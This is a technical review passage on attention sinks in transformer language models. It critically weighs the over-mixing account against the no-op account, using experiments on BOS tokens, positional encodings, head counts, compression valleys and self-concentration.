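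| Quantity | Without a sink | With a sink |
|---|---|---|
| *a* to itself, with residual term | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 |
| *b* to itself, with residual term | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 |
| *b* to *a* | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Path that stays at *a*, then moves to *b* | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.12 |
| Path that moves to *b*, then stays | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 | 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11 |
| Path sum from *a* to *b* | 1.75 | 0.23 |

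The sink cuts the path sum by 87%. It adds no path from *a* to *b*, because the first token attends only to itself and so receives nothing from *a*. The reduction compounds with depth. After ten layers with the same weights, the path sum is 966 without the sink and 3.6 with it.

By the 2024 definition, however, a sink makes over-squashing worse, because it reduces the influence of *a* on *b* and leaves *b* with less information about *a*. It still helps *b* stay distinct by improving the balance between *b*'s own content and everything else. The path sum from *b* to itself falls only from 2.25 to 1.21, while the path sum from *a* to *b* drops from 78% of *b*'s own path sum to 19%.

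The example also shows why deeper models might need stronger sinks. If every content token gives the sink a weight of *s* in every head, the path sums from all content tokens to one of them add up to

$$\big(1+H(1-s)\big)^{L}$$

With one head, keeping this total at 10 requires a sink weight of 0.74 in a model with 10 layers and 0.98 in one with 100. Adding heads also raises the required weight. Barbero and colleagues expect longer contexts to have the same effect, but the number of tokens does not appear in this total, because a longer text adds paths and each path carries less weight. Their prediction about context length therefore needs a separate argument, and they cite a proof by Petar Veličković and colleagues that attention cannot stay focused on a few tokens once the text is long enough.

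The result is only an upper bound, so a sink can lower the bound without lowering the true sensitivity. The bound may also be very loose. If $C_{\max}$ is 1.5, the factor in front of the sum exceeds 400,000 in a 32-layer model.

Barbero and colleagues also treat the attention weights as fixed, leaving out derivatives through the softmax. But changing *a* also changes its key, and therefore how much *b* attends to *a*. The sink weight *s* changes at a rate of *s*(1 − *s*) per unit of its logit, which is 0.25 at *s* = 0.5 but less than 0.05 at *s* = 0.95. Strong sinks therefore dampen this effect too, but only for small changes. A new token that switches a head on, as an apostrophe does in Gemma's apostrophe head, can have a large effect that the bound does not include.

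### Changing one word in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues (2025) tested sensitivity directly by giving Gemma 7B two versions of a paragraph about Shakespeare, with the same number of tokens, that differed only in calling him the "greatest" or the "best" writer in English. They compared the representations of the two versions throughout the model, with and without a BOS token in front. The effect of the changed word spread much further without BOS, as the account predicts.

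They also plotted the attention maps of four heads. Without BOS, the heads spread their attention much more smoothly over the text. Attention to the text must increase somewhat, because the attention that went to BOS has to go elsewhere. If a head gives BOS a weight of 0.8 and its other logits stay the same, removing BOS multiplies every remaining weight by five, as in the two-token example, where the weight from *b* to *a* rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

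Another token in the text could have become the sink, but none did in these heads, which suggests that Gemma depends specifically on BOS. This dependence is also a problem for the experiment. Without BOS, the model receives input unlike its training data, and models that Barbero and colleagues trained with a fixed BOS token predict far worse when it is missing. Some of the extra sensitivity may therefore come from general malfunction. Dong and colleagues raised a similar concern about their own tests, because removing residual connections from a trained model gives its feed-forward layers unfamiliar inputs.

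The experiment is good evidence that the BOS token limits how far a change spreads in Gemma, though it tested only one changed word in one paragraph. It cannot show that models form sinks for this purpose, because any head that has learned to rely on a sink will mix tokens more when the sink is removed.

### The spread of representations as prompts grow

In a further experiment, Barbero and colleagues measured collapse instead of sensitivity. They asked Gemma 7B to add up increasingly long lists of two-digit numbers and computed the spread μ at the last layer. The spread was considerably larger with BOS than without it, and the gap grew with prompt length. They take this as a sign that the sink keeps the token representations distinct.

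The growing gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because μ adds up contributions from all tokens. If each of *n* tokens is at a distance *r* from the mean, μ equals $r\sqrt n$. If this distance is always 2 with BOS and 1 without it, the gap in μ grows from 10 at 100 tokens to 20 at 400, even though no token has moved closer to the mean. To show that collapse gets worse with length, one would have to divide μ by $\sqrt n$ or compare the ratio of μ with BOS to μ without it across lengths.

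The BOS token's own vector can also distort the measure. If 99 tokens have vectors of length 1 and BOS has a massive activation that gives its vector a length of 1,000, the spread is about 995 whether the other 99 vectors are identical or unrelated. This matters less at the last layer, since *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports that vector lengths become more equal towards the end of a model. A clean comparison would still leave BOS out and measure only the tokens that both prompts share.

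The same paper shows how misleading such a vector can be. It measures the entropy of the representation matrix, which is low when one direction dominates. In Llama 3 8B, the researchers kept the BOS token but removed what the first feed-forward layer adds to it. BOS no longer developed a massive activation, and the sink rate in the affected layers fell from at least 0.85 to zero. The entropy rose from 0.02 bits to between 0.4 and 0.5, so the representations appeared more varied without a sink, the opposite of the result in Gemma. This is probably because one huge BOS vector lowers the entropy and raises μ, even if the other tokens stay the same. We therefore can't tell from either number whether the sink keeps the content tokens apart.

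### Over-mixing and the no-op account

The over-mixing account is compatible with the no-op account. Barbero and colleagues describe sinks as a way to build approximate no-ops, and they add a reason why a deep model benefits from having many idle heads at once.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* suggests that a model first gathers context and then uses sinks to stop mixing before it does harm. Attention is spread widely in the early layers, which make up as much as the first fifth of the model. Sinks then dominate until about 85% of the way through, and attention becomes more local in the last layers. This pattern fits the proposal, but much the same pattern would also be expected if the middle layers simply contained more specialized heads with little to do on most tokens. In Pythia 410M, sinks in the middle layers were stronger for some prompts than for others, while early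 mixing hardly varied. Such dependence on the text is what one would expect if heads switch off when they find nothing relevant.

The two reasons for a head to be idle may be hard to tell apart during training. A head learns to output little at a token if its output there makes predictions worse, and unwanted mixing is one way that can happen. But over-mixing through depth cannot be the only reason sinks form, because they also form in the one-layer models of Guo and colleagues and of Ran-Milo, where mixing cannot accumulate across layers.

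A no-op also requires a head's output to be close to zero, whereas a limit on mixing requires only that the output carry no information from other content tokens. Súkeník and colleagues call a no-op a "hard attention switch" and use "soft attention switch" for a broader category that also includes diagonal attention. A head with diagonal attention can change a token substantially without mixing it with any other. The need to limit mixing therefore explains why a head might stop passing information between tokens, but not why it would use a sink to do so, or why the sink's value vector is usually small.

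## Sinks as a limit on mixing between tokens: the tests

If models form sinks to limit mixing, conditions that increase mixing should produce more sinks. Barbero and colleagues therefore predicted that sinks would become more common as training texts get longer and as models get larger, and that they would form on the first token whether or not it is a BOS token. All three tests came out as predicted, but most of the results also have other explanations, and some conflict with later experiments.

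### Longer training texts

For the first test, Barbero and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, and varied the length of the training texts. The models trained on 128-token texts formed almost no sinks. With longer texts, sinks developed faster and ended up in more heads, though this increase eventually levelled off. All the models reached similar validation losses.

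The result at 128 tokens counts against the simplest version of the no-op account, because short texts should also often contain nothing relevant to a head. But the trend could also arise because a sink needs a higher logit to get the same share of attention in a longer text. Suppose one head learns to give the sink a quarter of its attention at the end of a 128-token text, and another learns to do so at the end of a 2,048-token text. If all content keys have a logit of 0, the first head needs a sink logit of 3.7 and the second needs 6.5. On a 512-token test text, the first head gives the sink an average weight of 0.21 and the second gives it 0.75. Only the second passes the threshold of 0.3, although both learned the same share. To avoid this effect, the test texts must be no longer than the shortest training texts.

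Shangwen Sun and colleagues met this condition by measuring sinks in texts of 64 tokens. They varied which positions counted towards the training loss of their 7-billion-parameter model:

| Positions counted in the loss | Sink rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 12.4 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 10.6 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 10.1 |
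| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 10.6 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 10.0 |

Raising the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens increased the sink rate by only four points. The rate could still drop sharply below 256 tokens, which would reconcile the two studies. But it is hard to see why the pressure from over-mixing would nearly reach its maximum by 256 tokens and barely grow when the length increases another sixteenfold. The studies also differ in model size and training. Sun and colleagues state a training budget of 100 billion tokens, but their listed settings, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, amount to 10 billion.

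The last four rows are a greater problem for the over-mixing account. These models were trained to predict only tokens far into the text, where mixing should be most harmful, yet they formed the fewest sinks. One weakness is that sinks were measured on the first 64 tokens, whose predictions never counted in the loss. A sink logit high enough for position 3,000 would also dominate a short text, but only if the queries of early tokens favour the sink too, which these models had little reason to learn. Measuring attention at the late positions would show whether the sinks had really gone.

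If they had, the perplexity of 10.0 in the last row would contradict Barbero and colleagues' claim that sinks are "necessary for effective long-context learning". Models with output gates already count against that claim, since they handle long texts well with hardly any sinks. But these models do not refute the broader idea that models must limit mixing, because a closed gate also limits mixing.

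### Larger models

Barbero and colleagues tested the effect of model size by measuring sinks in Meta's Llama 3.1 models on 170 prompts, with the threshold at 0.8. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the average number of heads in each layer that fall below the threshold.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Sink rate | Heads per layer below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 45.97% | 17 |
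| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 64 | 73.49% | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 128 | 78.29% | 28 |

The share of heads with a strong sink rises with model size, as predicted. But the sensitivity bound behind the prediction sums attention over all the heads in a layer, so the number of heads that still mix tokens matters more than their share. This number is the same in the 8B and 70B models and higher in the 405B model, even though the larger models are deeper. The count is only a rough guide to mixing, because a head below the threshold for a strong sink may still give the sink much of its attention. Still, the pattern looks more like the addition of many heads that are idle most of the time than a reduction in mixing. The no-op account would predict the same pattern if heads become more specialized as their number grows.

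The three models also differ in width, number of heads and training, any of which could affect sinks. One possible cause is ruled out. According to Meta's specifications, the models are 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 dimensions wide, so each head has 128 dimensions in all three. Head dimension would otherwise be a plausible cause, since narrow heads form few sinks. The full results from Sun and colleagues also show the effect of the number of heads:

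| Heads per layer | Dimensions per head | Sink rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 37.1% | 10.4 |
| 16 | 128 | 41.7% | 10.3 |
| 32 | 128 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 64 | 64 | 44.1% | 10.2 |
| 128 | 32 | 41.1% | 10.3 |
| 256 | 16 | 30.8% | 10.4 |
| 512 | 8 | 11.0% | 10.7 |

Barbero and colleagues expect models with more heads to need stronger sinks. The sink rate rises from 8 to 32 heads, but the model also gains parameters and predicts better. From 32 heads on, the total number of dimensions is fixed, so adding heads makes each one narrower. The sink rate then falls, probably because narrow heads have little room to separate the sink's key. So a model that needs sinks must also be able to form them. By Barbero and colleagues' account, the model with 512 heads should over-mix badly because it has many more heads and few sinks, yet its perplexity is only slightly worse.

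Training also affects the comparison. When Sun and colleagues doubled the number of training tokens without changing the architecture, the sink rate rose from 46.0% to 63.3%. When they cut the learning rate to a quarter, the sink rate fell to 18.6%. They regard the sink rate as a rough indicator of how well training went, so larger models might have more sinks partly because their training was more effective.

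None of these comparisons varies depth alone, which would test the account most directly. The closest is a model in which Sun and colleagues replaced every feed-forward block with another attention layer, doubling the number of layers that mix tokens. The sink rate rose to 73.9%, which fits the over-mixing account. However, a model that kept its feed-forward blocks but used an older design for them reached 69.3%, so the extra mixing may have contributed little.

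### A fixed BOS token

The third prediction was that the sink forms on the first token, whatever that token is. For training, developers usually join documents end to end and cut them into pieces of equal length, so a piece often starts in the middle of a document. Barbero and colleagues trained models with 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens in pieces of 2,048. One model was trained with a BOS token at the start of each piece, and another with only markers between documents. The table gives results for test texts of 512 to 2,048 tokens.

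| Training | Start of the test text | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers between documents only | Marker | 65.10% | 2.69 |
| Markers between documents only | Ordinary word | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| BOS always first | BOS | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| BOS always first | Ordinary word | 0.05% | 7.56 |

The model used whatever token came first as the sink when it had no fixed BOS token, as predicted, but came to depend completely on BOS when it had one. Removing BOS then eliminated the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, or perplexity from about 15 to 1,900. Masking attention between documents did not change this dependence.

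As in the Gemma experiment, the failure without BOS shows how much a trained model relies on its sink but not what the sink is for.

Comparing the two models under their normal conditions is more informative. They have the same depth, context length and loss, so the danger of over-mixing should be about equal, yet the sink rate is 91% in one and 65% in the other. A token that is identical in every text is probably easier to turn into a sink, and the additional sinks brought no measurable benefit. The sink rate therefore reflects how easily a model can form sinks, as well as any need for them.

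### When denser attention makes tokens more alike

All these experiments count sinks and infer the mixing. Súkeník and colleagues examined the effect of mixing on the tokens themselves. They did so by moving gradually from diagonal to uniform attention. Write $z_i$ for the normalized vector of token *i* and β for the factor that restores its original size. *W* is the head's combined value and output matrix. After one attention step with a residual connection, token *i* becomes

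$$y_i(\lambda)=\beta z_i+(1-\lambda)\,Wz_i+\lambda\,W\,\frac1i\sum_{j\le i}z_j$$

Attention is diagonal at λ = 0 and uniform at λ = 1. Súkeník and colleagues started from diagonal attention because it removes mixing between tokens but keeps the head's output. If they had started from a sink with a zero value vector, increasing λ would only have scaled up the uniform average.

Now split each token vector into the average of all tokens, $\bar z$, and its own deviation, $\varepsilon_i$. Let *B* be the covariance of a token's deviation minus the covariance between the deviations of two different tokens, so that *B* describes how tokens differ. Súkeník and colleagues prove two sufficient conditions for an approximation of the average cosine similarity, provided that tokens point in broadly similar directions:

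$$\beta\,\mathrm{tr}(BW)>0\;\Rightarrow\;\text{denser attention makes tokens more alike}$$

$$\beta\,\mathrm{tr}(BW)+\mathrm{tr}(BW^{\top}W)<0\;\Rightarrow\;\text{denser attention makes tokens less alike}$$

The simplest case is a matrix that only multiplies vectors by a number *w*. Suppose that β is 1, that $\bar z$ and every deviation have length 1, and that the deviations are orthogonal to one another and to $\bar z$. The similarity between two tokens is then 0.5. Diagonal attention multiplies the whole vector by 1 + *w* and leaves the similarity unchanged. Under uniform attention in a long text, the deviations average out, so the head adds only $w\bar z$. With *w* = 0.5, the shared part grows to 1.5 while the deviation stays at 1, and the similarity rises to 0.69. With *w* = −0.5, the shared part shrinks to 0.5 and the similarity falls to 0.20, so averaging over tokens can make them more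 distinct if the head subtracts the average.

In the four models that Súkeník and colleagues measured, about half of the heads met the first condition and few met the second. A random matrix would meet the first condition about half of the time, and the second is harder to meet because its second term can never be negative. The counts therefore do not show that training has made heads prone to over-mixing. Many heads met neither condition, so the test does not classify them.

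Stronger evidence comes from measuring similarity directly on 50 sequences of web text. In Llama 3 8B, applying *W* without any mixing made tokens less alike on average. Adding the learned attention pattern left them slightly more alike than before the step, and uniform attention made them much more alike. Súkeník and colleagues enlarged each head's output to match the size of the token vectors, so one real head has a smaller effect than these results suggest. But the effects had the same direction in all four models, which supports the premise of the over-mixing account.

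### Diagonal attention as an alternative to sinks

Diagonal attention, in which tokens attend to themselves, also prevents mixing, and Súkeník and colleagues found that some heads use it. In 6% of heads in GPT2-medium, 0.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and 9.5% in Gemma 7B, at least 40% of the attention is diagonal. The figure for Llama is low mainly because nearly all its heads have sinks. Of its heads without sinks, more than a tenth are diagonal.

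*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* also describes heads that attend to the current token, mainly in the last layers but in Gemma 7B in the early layers too. The paper suggests that these heads limit mixing while strengthening what is already in each token, which a sink with a small value vector cannot do.

The need to limit mixing therefore cannot explain why sinks are so much more common. Súkeník and colleagues offer two reasons, one for heads that must output nothing and one for heads that may change a token but must not mix it with others.

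### Why a zero output requires a sink

The first reason applies to the hard attention switch. Súkeník and colleagues consider a head that must output zero for some "dormant" tokens and copy an earlier token for others. They assume that BOS has a zero value vector. A dormant token could then produce a zero output in three ways:

- It attends to BOS.
- It attends to several tokens whose value vectors cancel out.
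- It attends to itself and has a value vector of zero.

The third way fails if the head may have to copy the same token later, because a zero value vector would leave nothing to copy. Cancellation is impossible if the token vectors are linearly independent, or if they all lie on the same side of some plane through the origin, since a weighted average with positive weights then stays on that side. Both conditions rule out cancellation only if the head's value and output matrices preserve every direction in which tokens vary, which the proof ensures by requiring the head's outputs to span as many dimensions as its inputs. Under these conditions, dormant tokens must attend only to BOS.

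Súkeník and colleagues checked the geometry in GPT2-small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B. In the middle layers, none of the 256 other tokens in a text had a positive cosine similarity with BOS, so they do lie on one side of a plane. This arrangement also makes sinks easy to build, because a head can give BOS a high logit by scoring keys higher the further they point away from the query.

Conversely, attending only to such a sink gives a zero output, so sinks and zero output are equivalent for these heads. The result explains, without relying on mixing across layers, why a no-op takes the form of a sink. But it depends on exact zeros and a perfectly trained head, whereas real heads only come close to zero.

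### Why diagonal attention costs more

A soft attention switch can use either a sink or diagonal attention. Súkeník and colleagues argue that sinks usually incur a smaller penalty under weight decay, which penalizes large weights. For a given product of the query and key matrices, the lowest possible penalty is proportional to the sum of the product's singular values.

Suppose that *n* tokens have orthogonal vectors of length 1, and that each query's preferred key needs a logit κ higher than the others. A sink requires all queries to match the same key, which takes a matrix with a single nonzero singular value, κ√*n*. Diagonal attention requires each query to match a different key, which takes *n* singular values of size κ. With 100 tokens, the singular values sum to 10κ for the sink and 100κ for diagonal attention.

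This comparison leaves out the rest of the layer. If the change that diagonal attention makes to a token is useful, a model with a sink needs weights in its feed-forward block to make the same change. Súkeník and colleagues accounted for these weights in a task where some tokens must copy the previous token and the others must double their own vector. For suitable position codes, they prove that the weight requirement grows at most with the logarithm of the text length for the sink solution, and in proportion to the length for the diagonal solution. In single layers trained on texts of more than 100 tokens, the requirement grew as the 0.09th power of the length with a sink and the 0.94th power with diagonal attention. At those rates, a text ten times as long would multiply the requirement by about 1.2 with a sink and almost 9 with diagonal attention.

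Diagonal attention is also hard to produce when a text contains many similar tokens, because a query must pick out its own key from many nearly identical ones. In a second task, diagonal attention became harder to produce as this similarity increased, but a sink did not.

The theorems assume that the model adds position codes to the token vectors. Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys so that their product depends on the distance between tokens. If all tokens share a direction, a head can give them the same query and key before the rotation. The logit is then highest at a distance of zero, so each token attends most to itself. Such a head needs only one singular value, which suggests that diagonal attention could be much easier to achieve in these models. Súkeník and colleagues leave an exact comparison for RoPE to future work.

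When Sun and colleagues turned off weight decay, the sink rate fell from 46.0% to 33.8%. Penalising large weights may therefore encourage sinks, but it is probably not their main cause, because most of them form without an explicit penalty. Part of the fall may also come from less effective training, since perplexity rose from 10.1 to 10.4.

### Compression valleys

Another finding seems to contradict the over-mixing account altogether. If sinks keep tokens distinct, representations should be most varied in the layers with the most sinks. Instead, the usual measure of variety drops sharply in the middle layers, in what researchers call a compression valley. The measure is the matrix entropy mentioned earlier. With $\sigma_j$ for the singular values of the matrix *X* that has one row per token, it is

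$$H(X)=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j,\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}$$

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* found that in six models, the entropy fell around the layer where the BOS vector became hundreds or thousands of times longer and sinks appeared.

The paper proves that one very long vector is enough to cause the drop. Let *M* be the squared length of the BOS vector and *R* the sum of the squared lengths of all other token vectors. Let α, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the other vectors line up with BOS. Then

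$$p_1\;\ge\;\frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}$$

If the BOS vector has length 1,000 and the vectors of 99 other tokens have length 1, then $p_1$ is at least 0.9999, even with α = 0, and the entropy of the whole matrix is at most about 0.002 bits. The entropy of the other 99 rows alone can range from zero, if they are identical, to 6.6 bits, if they are at right angles to one another. A compression valley therefore shows that BOS has a very long vector, but it provides almost no information about whether the other tokens remain distinct.

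The contradiction is therefore only apparent. Measurements in trained models agree with this reading. Changes in the entropy from layer to layer have a correlation of −0.9 with the length of the BOS vector, while changes in that length have a correlation of only 0.58 with changes in the sink rate. In some models, sinks survived when the researchers prevented the compression.

The paper interprets the valley as useful compression, partly because middle layers give the best features for classifying texts. Simple classifiers trained on representations from layers between 25% and 75% of the model's depth did 10% to 20% better than those trained on early or late layers. But these classifiers distinguish between texts, so their results do not show whether the tokens within a text are distinct.

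The same paper also measures mixing directly, using the average entropy of a token's attention weights, which is high when attention is spread widely. This entropy drops from 0.70–0.75 to 0.3–0.4 after the first few layers. Attention to content does become more limited where sinks take over, but this follows almost automatically from placing most of the weight on one token. However, Barbero and colleagues describe the middle layers of the Llama 3.1 models as the more active ones. Their stricter threshold of 0.8 may explain the difference, but the two descriptions do not fit together well.

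### Changes that precede a sink

If sinks are a response to tokens becoming alike, tokens should become alike before sinks form, so the order of events within a model could help to test the account. The training checkpoints examined are too far apart to show this order. In the Pythia models, the long BOS vector, the low entropy and the sinks are all present by step 1,000, the first checkpoint examined after step 1. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, looked for the order across layers instead.

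In some models, the layer where the sink forms varies from prompt to prompt. Yang and Song defined this layer as the first in which at least half of the heads give the first token an average weight above 0.3. To test whether the singular values of the token matrix indicate how soon a sink will form, they compared prompts at the same layer of the same model, before any sink had formed. Sinks tend to form at a typical depth, so in a comparison across layers, a predictor could succeed just by tracking depth.

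A predictor using only the current attention weights ranked prompts by how likely a sink was to form one layer later, with an average precision of 0.857, where 1 is perfect. Adding the singular values raised this to 0.913. In the strictest comparison, the singular values improved the prediction for sinks due within two or three layers but not within four. The distribution of singular values therefore seems to change two or three layers before the sink appears.

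The massive activation does not explain when the sink forms. In Qwen3, the sink formed at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40, but the massive activation appeared at layer 6 in both groups, so in the first group it came after the sink.

The pattern may not be general. In Gemma and Llama models, sinks form so early that there are hardly any earlier layers to examine. In Qwen3, the improvement was positive on 372 new prompts, but its confidence interval included zero. With texts of 256 tokens, nearly all prompts in Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 formed sinks at the same layer, which left nothing to compare.

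Yang and Song also tested whether the change affects later sinks. After a layer had computed its attention, they altered the singular values of its output while keeping the average token, the directions and the total variation fixed. They pushed the values either towards or away from the state typical of prompts about to form a sink. Later sink strength differed between the two interventions by 0.008 in Qwen2.5, 0.015 in GLM-Z1 and 0.056 in gpt-oss. These effects are small, but each was larger than the effects of nearly all random changes of the same size.

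The direction of the effect is harder to reconcile with the over-mixing account. A push towards the typical pre-sink state strengthened later sinks in gpt-oss but weakened them in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1. If sinks formed in response to tokens becoming alike, this push should strengthen them in every model. The experiment tests this only indirectly, because the singular values describe the whole matrix, including the first token, and because over-mixing may shape a model's weights during training without triggering sinks in individual prompts.

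## Positional encoding, the causal mask and the first token

Whatever a sink does for a model, something must distinguish the token that becomes one. When a text starts with BOS, its first token is unusual in three ways. The token itself is distinctive, it has the first position code, and it is self-concentrated, meaning the causal mask lets it attend only to itself. To find out which of these matters, researchers have to vary them one at a time.

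The first token is also the only one that every token can attend to. This makes it a convenient sink but does not explain how a head distinguishes its key from the others.

### Moving the BOS token

Kiya and colleagues took 100 Wikipedia passages of 64 tokens each and swapped BOS with the token in position 16. They used three models whose tokenizers add BOS automatically. The table gives sink rates at a threshold of 0.3.

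| Model | Position 1, normal | Position 1, after the swap | Position 16, normal | Position 16, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.21% | 91.78% | 0.01% | 75.97% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98.79% | 88.56% | 0.00% | 43.12% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.33% | 16.75% | 0.00% | 63.76% |

BOS became a sink in its new position in all three models. It could attend to 15 earlier tokens there, so a distinctive token can become a sink without being self-concentrated. In the Llama models, most heads also had a sink on the ordinary token that was now first. At least two thirds of the heads in Llama 2 exceeded 0.3 at two positions. In Mistral, the sink mostly moved with BOS.

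A distinctive token and the first position can therefore each produce a sink, and models rely on them to different degrees. The degree probably depends on training data, since a model trained with BOS always first comes to depend on that token. Kiya and colleagues left BOS out of their remaining experiments to study the first position alone.

### The claim that rotary encoding favours the first token

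RoPE rotates each pair of coordinates in a query or key by an angle proportional to the token's position. If positions are numbered from zero, the first token's angle is zero, so RoPE leaves its key unchanged. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) argue in *What are you sinking?* that this gives the first token a computational advantage, which develops into a sink during training.

On their account, a sink is a reference point that gives all tokens a common coordinate system. They compared 16 trained models and distinguished three arrangements. Models with standard RoPE, such as Llama 3.2, have a single reference point at the start. Models with a rescaled version of RoPE, a group in which they include Qwen2.5, have several weaker ones. BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, which add a learned position vector to each token, have one at each end of the text.

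The algebra of RoPE contradicts the claimed advantage. Write $R_m$ for the rotation at position *m*, and $q_i$ and $k_j$ for the query and key before rotation. Rotating both vectors by the same angle does not change their product, so

$$(R_i q_i)\cdot(R_j k_j)=q_i\cdot R_{j-i}\,k_j$$

Rotary positional encoding affects the attention score between a query and a key only through the difference between their positions. Adding 100 to every position would therefore leave all attention weights unchanged, although no token would then have an unrotated key.

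If anything, RoPE tends to put the first token at a disadvantage. Suppose that a query and all keys point in the same direction before rotation, and that each position adds 0.01 radians of rotation. The cosine between the query and the first token's key is 0.54 if the query is 100 positions after the first token, compared with 0.99995 for the key of the token just before the query. In their work on position bias, Wu and colleagues prove that attention falls with distance when a head uses only slowly rotating coordinates and the angles stay below half a turn.

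The link between position codes and types of sink is also weak. GPT-2 adds learned position vectors, as BERT does, but its sink is on the first token only. Unlike GPT-2, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa have no causal mask and use a special token at each end of the input, which would explain their two reference points equally well. Ruscio and colleagues counted an average of 1.23 reference points in Qwen2.5-7B, the main example of a model with several, compared with 1.00 in Llama 3.2 3B. Kiya and colleagues found a sink on the first token in 82% of heads in the earlier Qwen2-7B, even without BOS.

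Sinks could be useful as reference points however they arise. Ruscio and colleagues propose this purpose and give the example of "The cat chased the mouse", in which "mouse" and "cat" relate to each other through BOS. But under a causal mask, BOS receives nothing from "cat". If both words attend to BOS equally, it adds the same vector to each, so the difference between them stays the same. The models with output gates described earlier predict at least as well with hardly any sinks, so tokens do not seem to need a sink for a stable orientation.

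Ruscio and colleagues support their account by measuring how connected and how concentrated attention is, but these measurements would look much the same if the sink were a no-op. The models they compare also differ in more than their positional encoding, so the comparison does not isolate its effect.

### Sinks without a position code

Gu and colleagues did vary it on its own. They trained their 60-million-parameter model with six positional schemes and otherwise identical settings:

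| Scheme | How it encodes position | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.35% | 3.81 |
| Sinusoidal | Adds a fixed wave pattern to each token vector | 32.73% | 3.74 |
| Learned | Adds a learned vector for each position | 33.13% | 3.79 |
| Relative | Adds a number that depends on distance to the logit | 35.53% | 5.45 |
| ALiBi | Subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from the logit | 20.78% | 3.71 |
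| RoPE | Rotates queries and keys | 18.18% | 3.73 |

Sinks formed on the first token under every positional scheme tested, and RoPE had the lowest rate. The model without positional encoding is the most informative case, because only the causal mask distinguishes the first position from the others. The model with relative encoding trained poorly, so its sink rate is weak evidence.

ALiBi works against a sink on the first token because it lowers attention logits in proportion to distance. In a model with eight heads, the penalty per token of distance ranges from 1/2 to 1/256, depending on the head. At a distance of 63 tokens, this lowers the logit by 31.5 in the head with the largest penalty and by about 0.25 in the head with the smallest. The sinks are presumably in the heads with small penalties.

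Both schemes that add a position vector produced sinks in about a third of heads, compared with about a fifth for ALiBi, RoPE and no positional encoding. An added vector marks the first token at the input, which may make a sink easier to form. Each scheme was tested on only one small model, so the difference could also have other causes.

Kiya and colleagues tested the role of RoPE in larger, trained models. They rotated the first token's key as if it stood at a random later position, and left its query and all other tokens unchanged. The sink rate on the first token changed by less than 2.5 percentage points in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2-7B and Pythia-1B. In Mistral-7B, it rose from 3.43% to 15.25%. If the first token attracted attention because its key was unrotated, the rate should have fallen sharply in all five models.

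This test covers only one token's key, and Kiya and colleagues acknowledge that RoPE might contribute in other ways. But the test, the algebra and the model without a position code together leave little support for the idea that RoPE selects the first token.

### Forcing a later token to attend only to itself

If the causal mask marks the first token by forcing it to attend only to itself, forcing a later token to do the same should turn it into a sink. Kiya and colleagues made the token in position 16 attend only to itself in every head of all layers, the first three layers, or the first layer alone. The table gives sink rates without BOS.

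| Model | Position 1, normal | Position 16, normal | Position 16, all layers | Position 16, first three layers | Position 16, first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.05% | 0.73% | 83.97% | 77.24% | 2.41% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92.18% | 0.12% | 74.24% | 66.70% | 13.10% |
| Qwen2-7B | 81.73% | 0.00% | 50.85% | 47.37% | 0.36% |
| Pythia-1B | 73.37% | 0.00% | 47.03% | 42.96% | 44.43% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.43% | 3.73% | 15.09% | 13.96% | 13.85% |

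The token in position 16 became a sink for about half or more of the heads in four models, and its neighbours did not. Changing three layers in the middle or near the end of the model had no effect. The first few layers therefore determine whether a token becomes a sink, which is consistent with massive activations appearing early. The effect also occurred at positions 8 and 32 and on two other text collections, though its size varied. In Llama 2, with texts of 128 tokens, the rate was 78.70% on Wikipedia passages and 46.42% on a broader mix of training text.

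Part of this result follows from the architecture. A RoPE model adds no positional encoding to its token embeddings, so a token starts with the same vector at any position. If it attends only to itself in every layer, no other token can affect it, and its hidden state in each layer is the same as it would be in the first position. It must therefore develop massive activations if it would have developed them there. The experiment also shows that later tokens attend to it, even though RoPE rotates its key differently than it would in the first position.

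The results at stricter thresholds fit this reading. In Llama 2, 92.48% of heads give position 16 an average weight above 0.2, but only 0.95% give it more than 0.5. The share of heads that give the first token more than 0.5 falls from 88.19% to 53.56%. Two tokens with similar keys split the attention that one sink would otherwise receive, so neither can easily get a weight above 0.5.

Mistral's weak response also makes sense, because without BOS only 3.43% of its heads use the first token as a sink, even though that token is as self-concentrated as any other model's. A copy of such a token should also be a weak sink. The somewhat higher rate at position 16 may arise because different words occur there than at the start of a passage. Self-concentration is therefore not enough to produce a sink in every model, since the model must also have learned to respond to it.

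### Value-non-mixing and repeated tokens

Kiya and colleagues suggest that self-concentration works through its effect on the head's output. Most tokens receive a mixture of value vectors, but a self-concentrated token receives only its own. They call this state value-non-mixing. At position *i*, it means that every value vector with a nonzero weight equals the token's own:

$$\{v_j : j\le i,\ \alpha_{ij}>0\}=\{v_i\}\quad\Rightarrow\quad o_i=v_i$$

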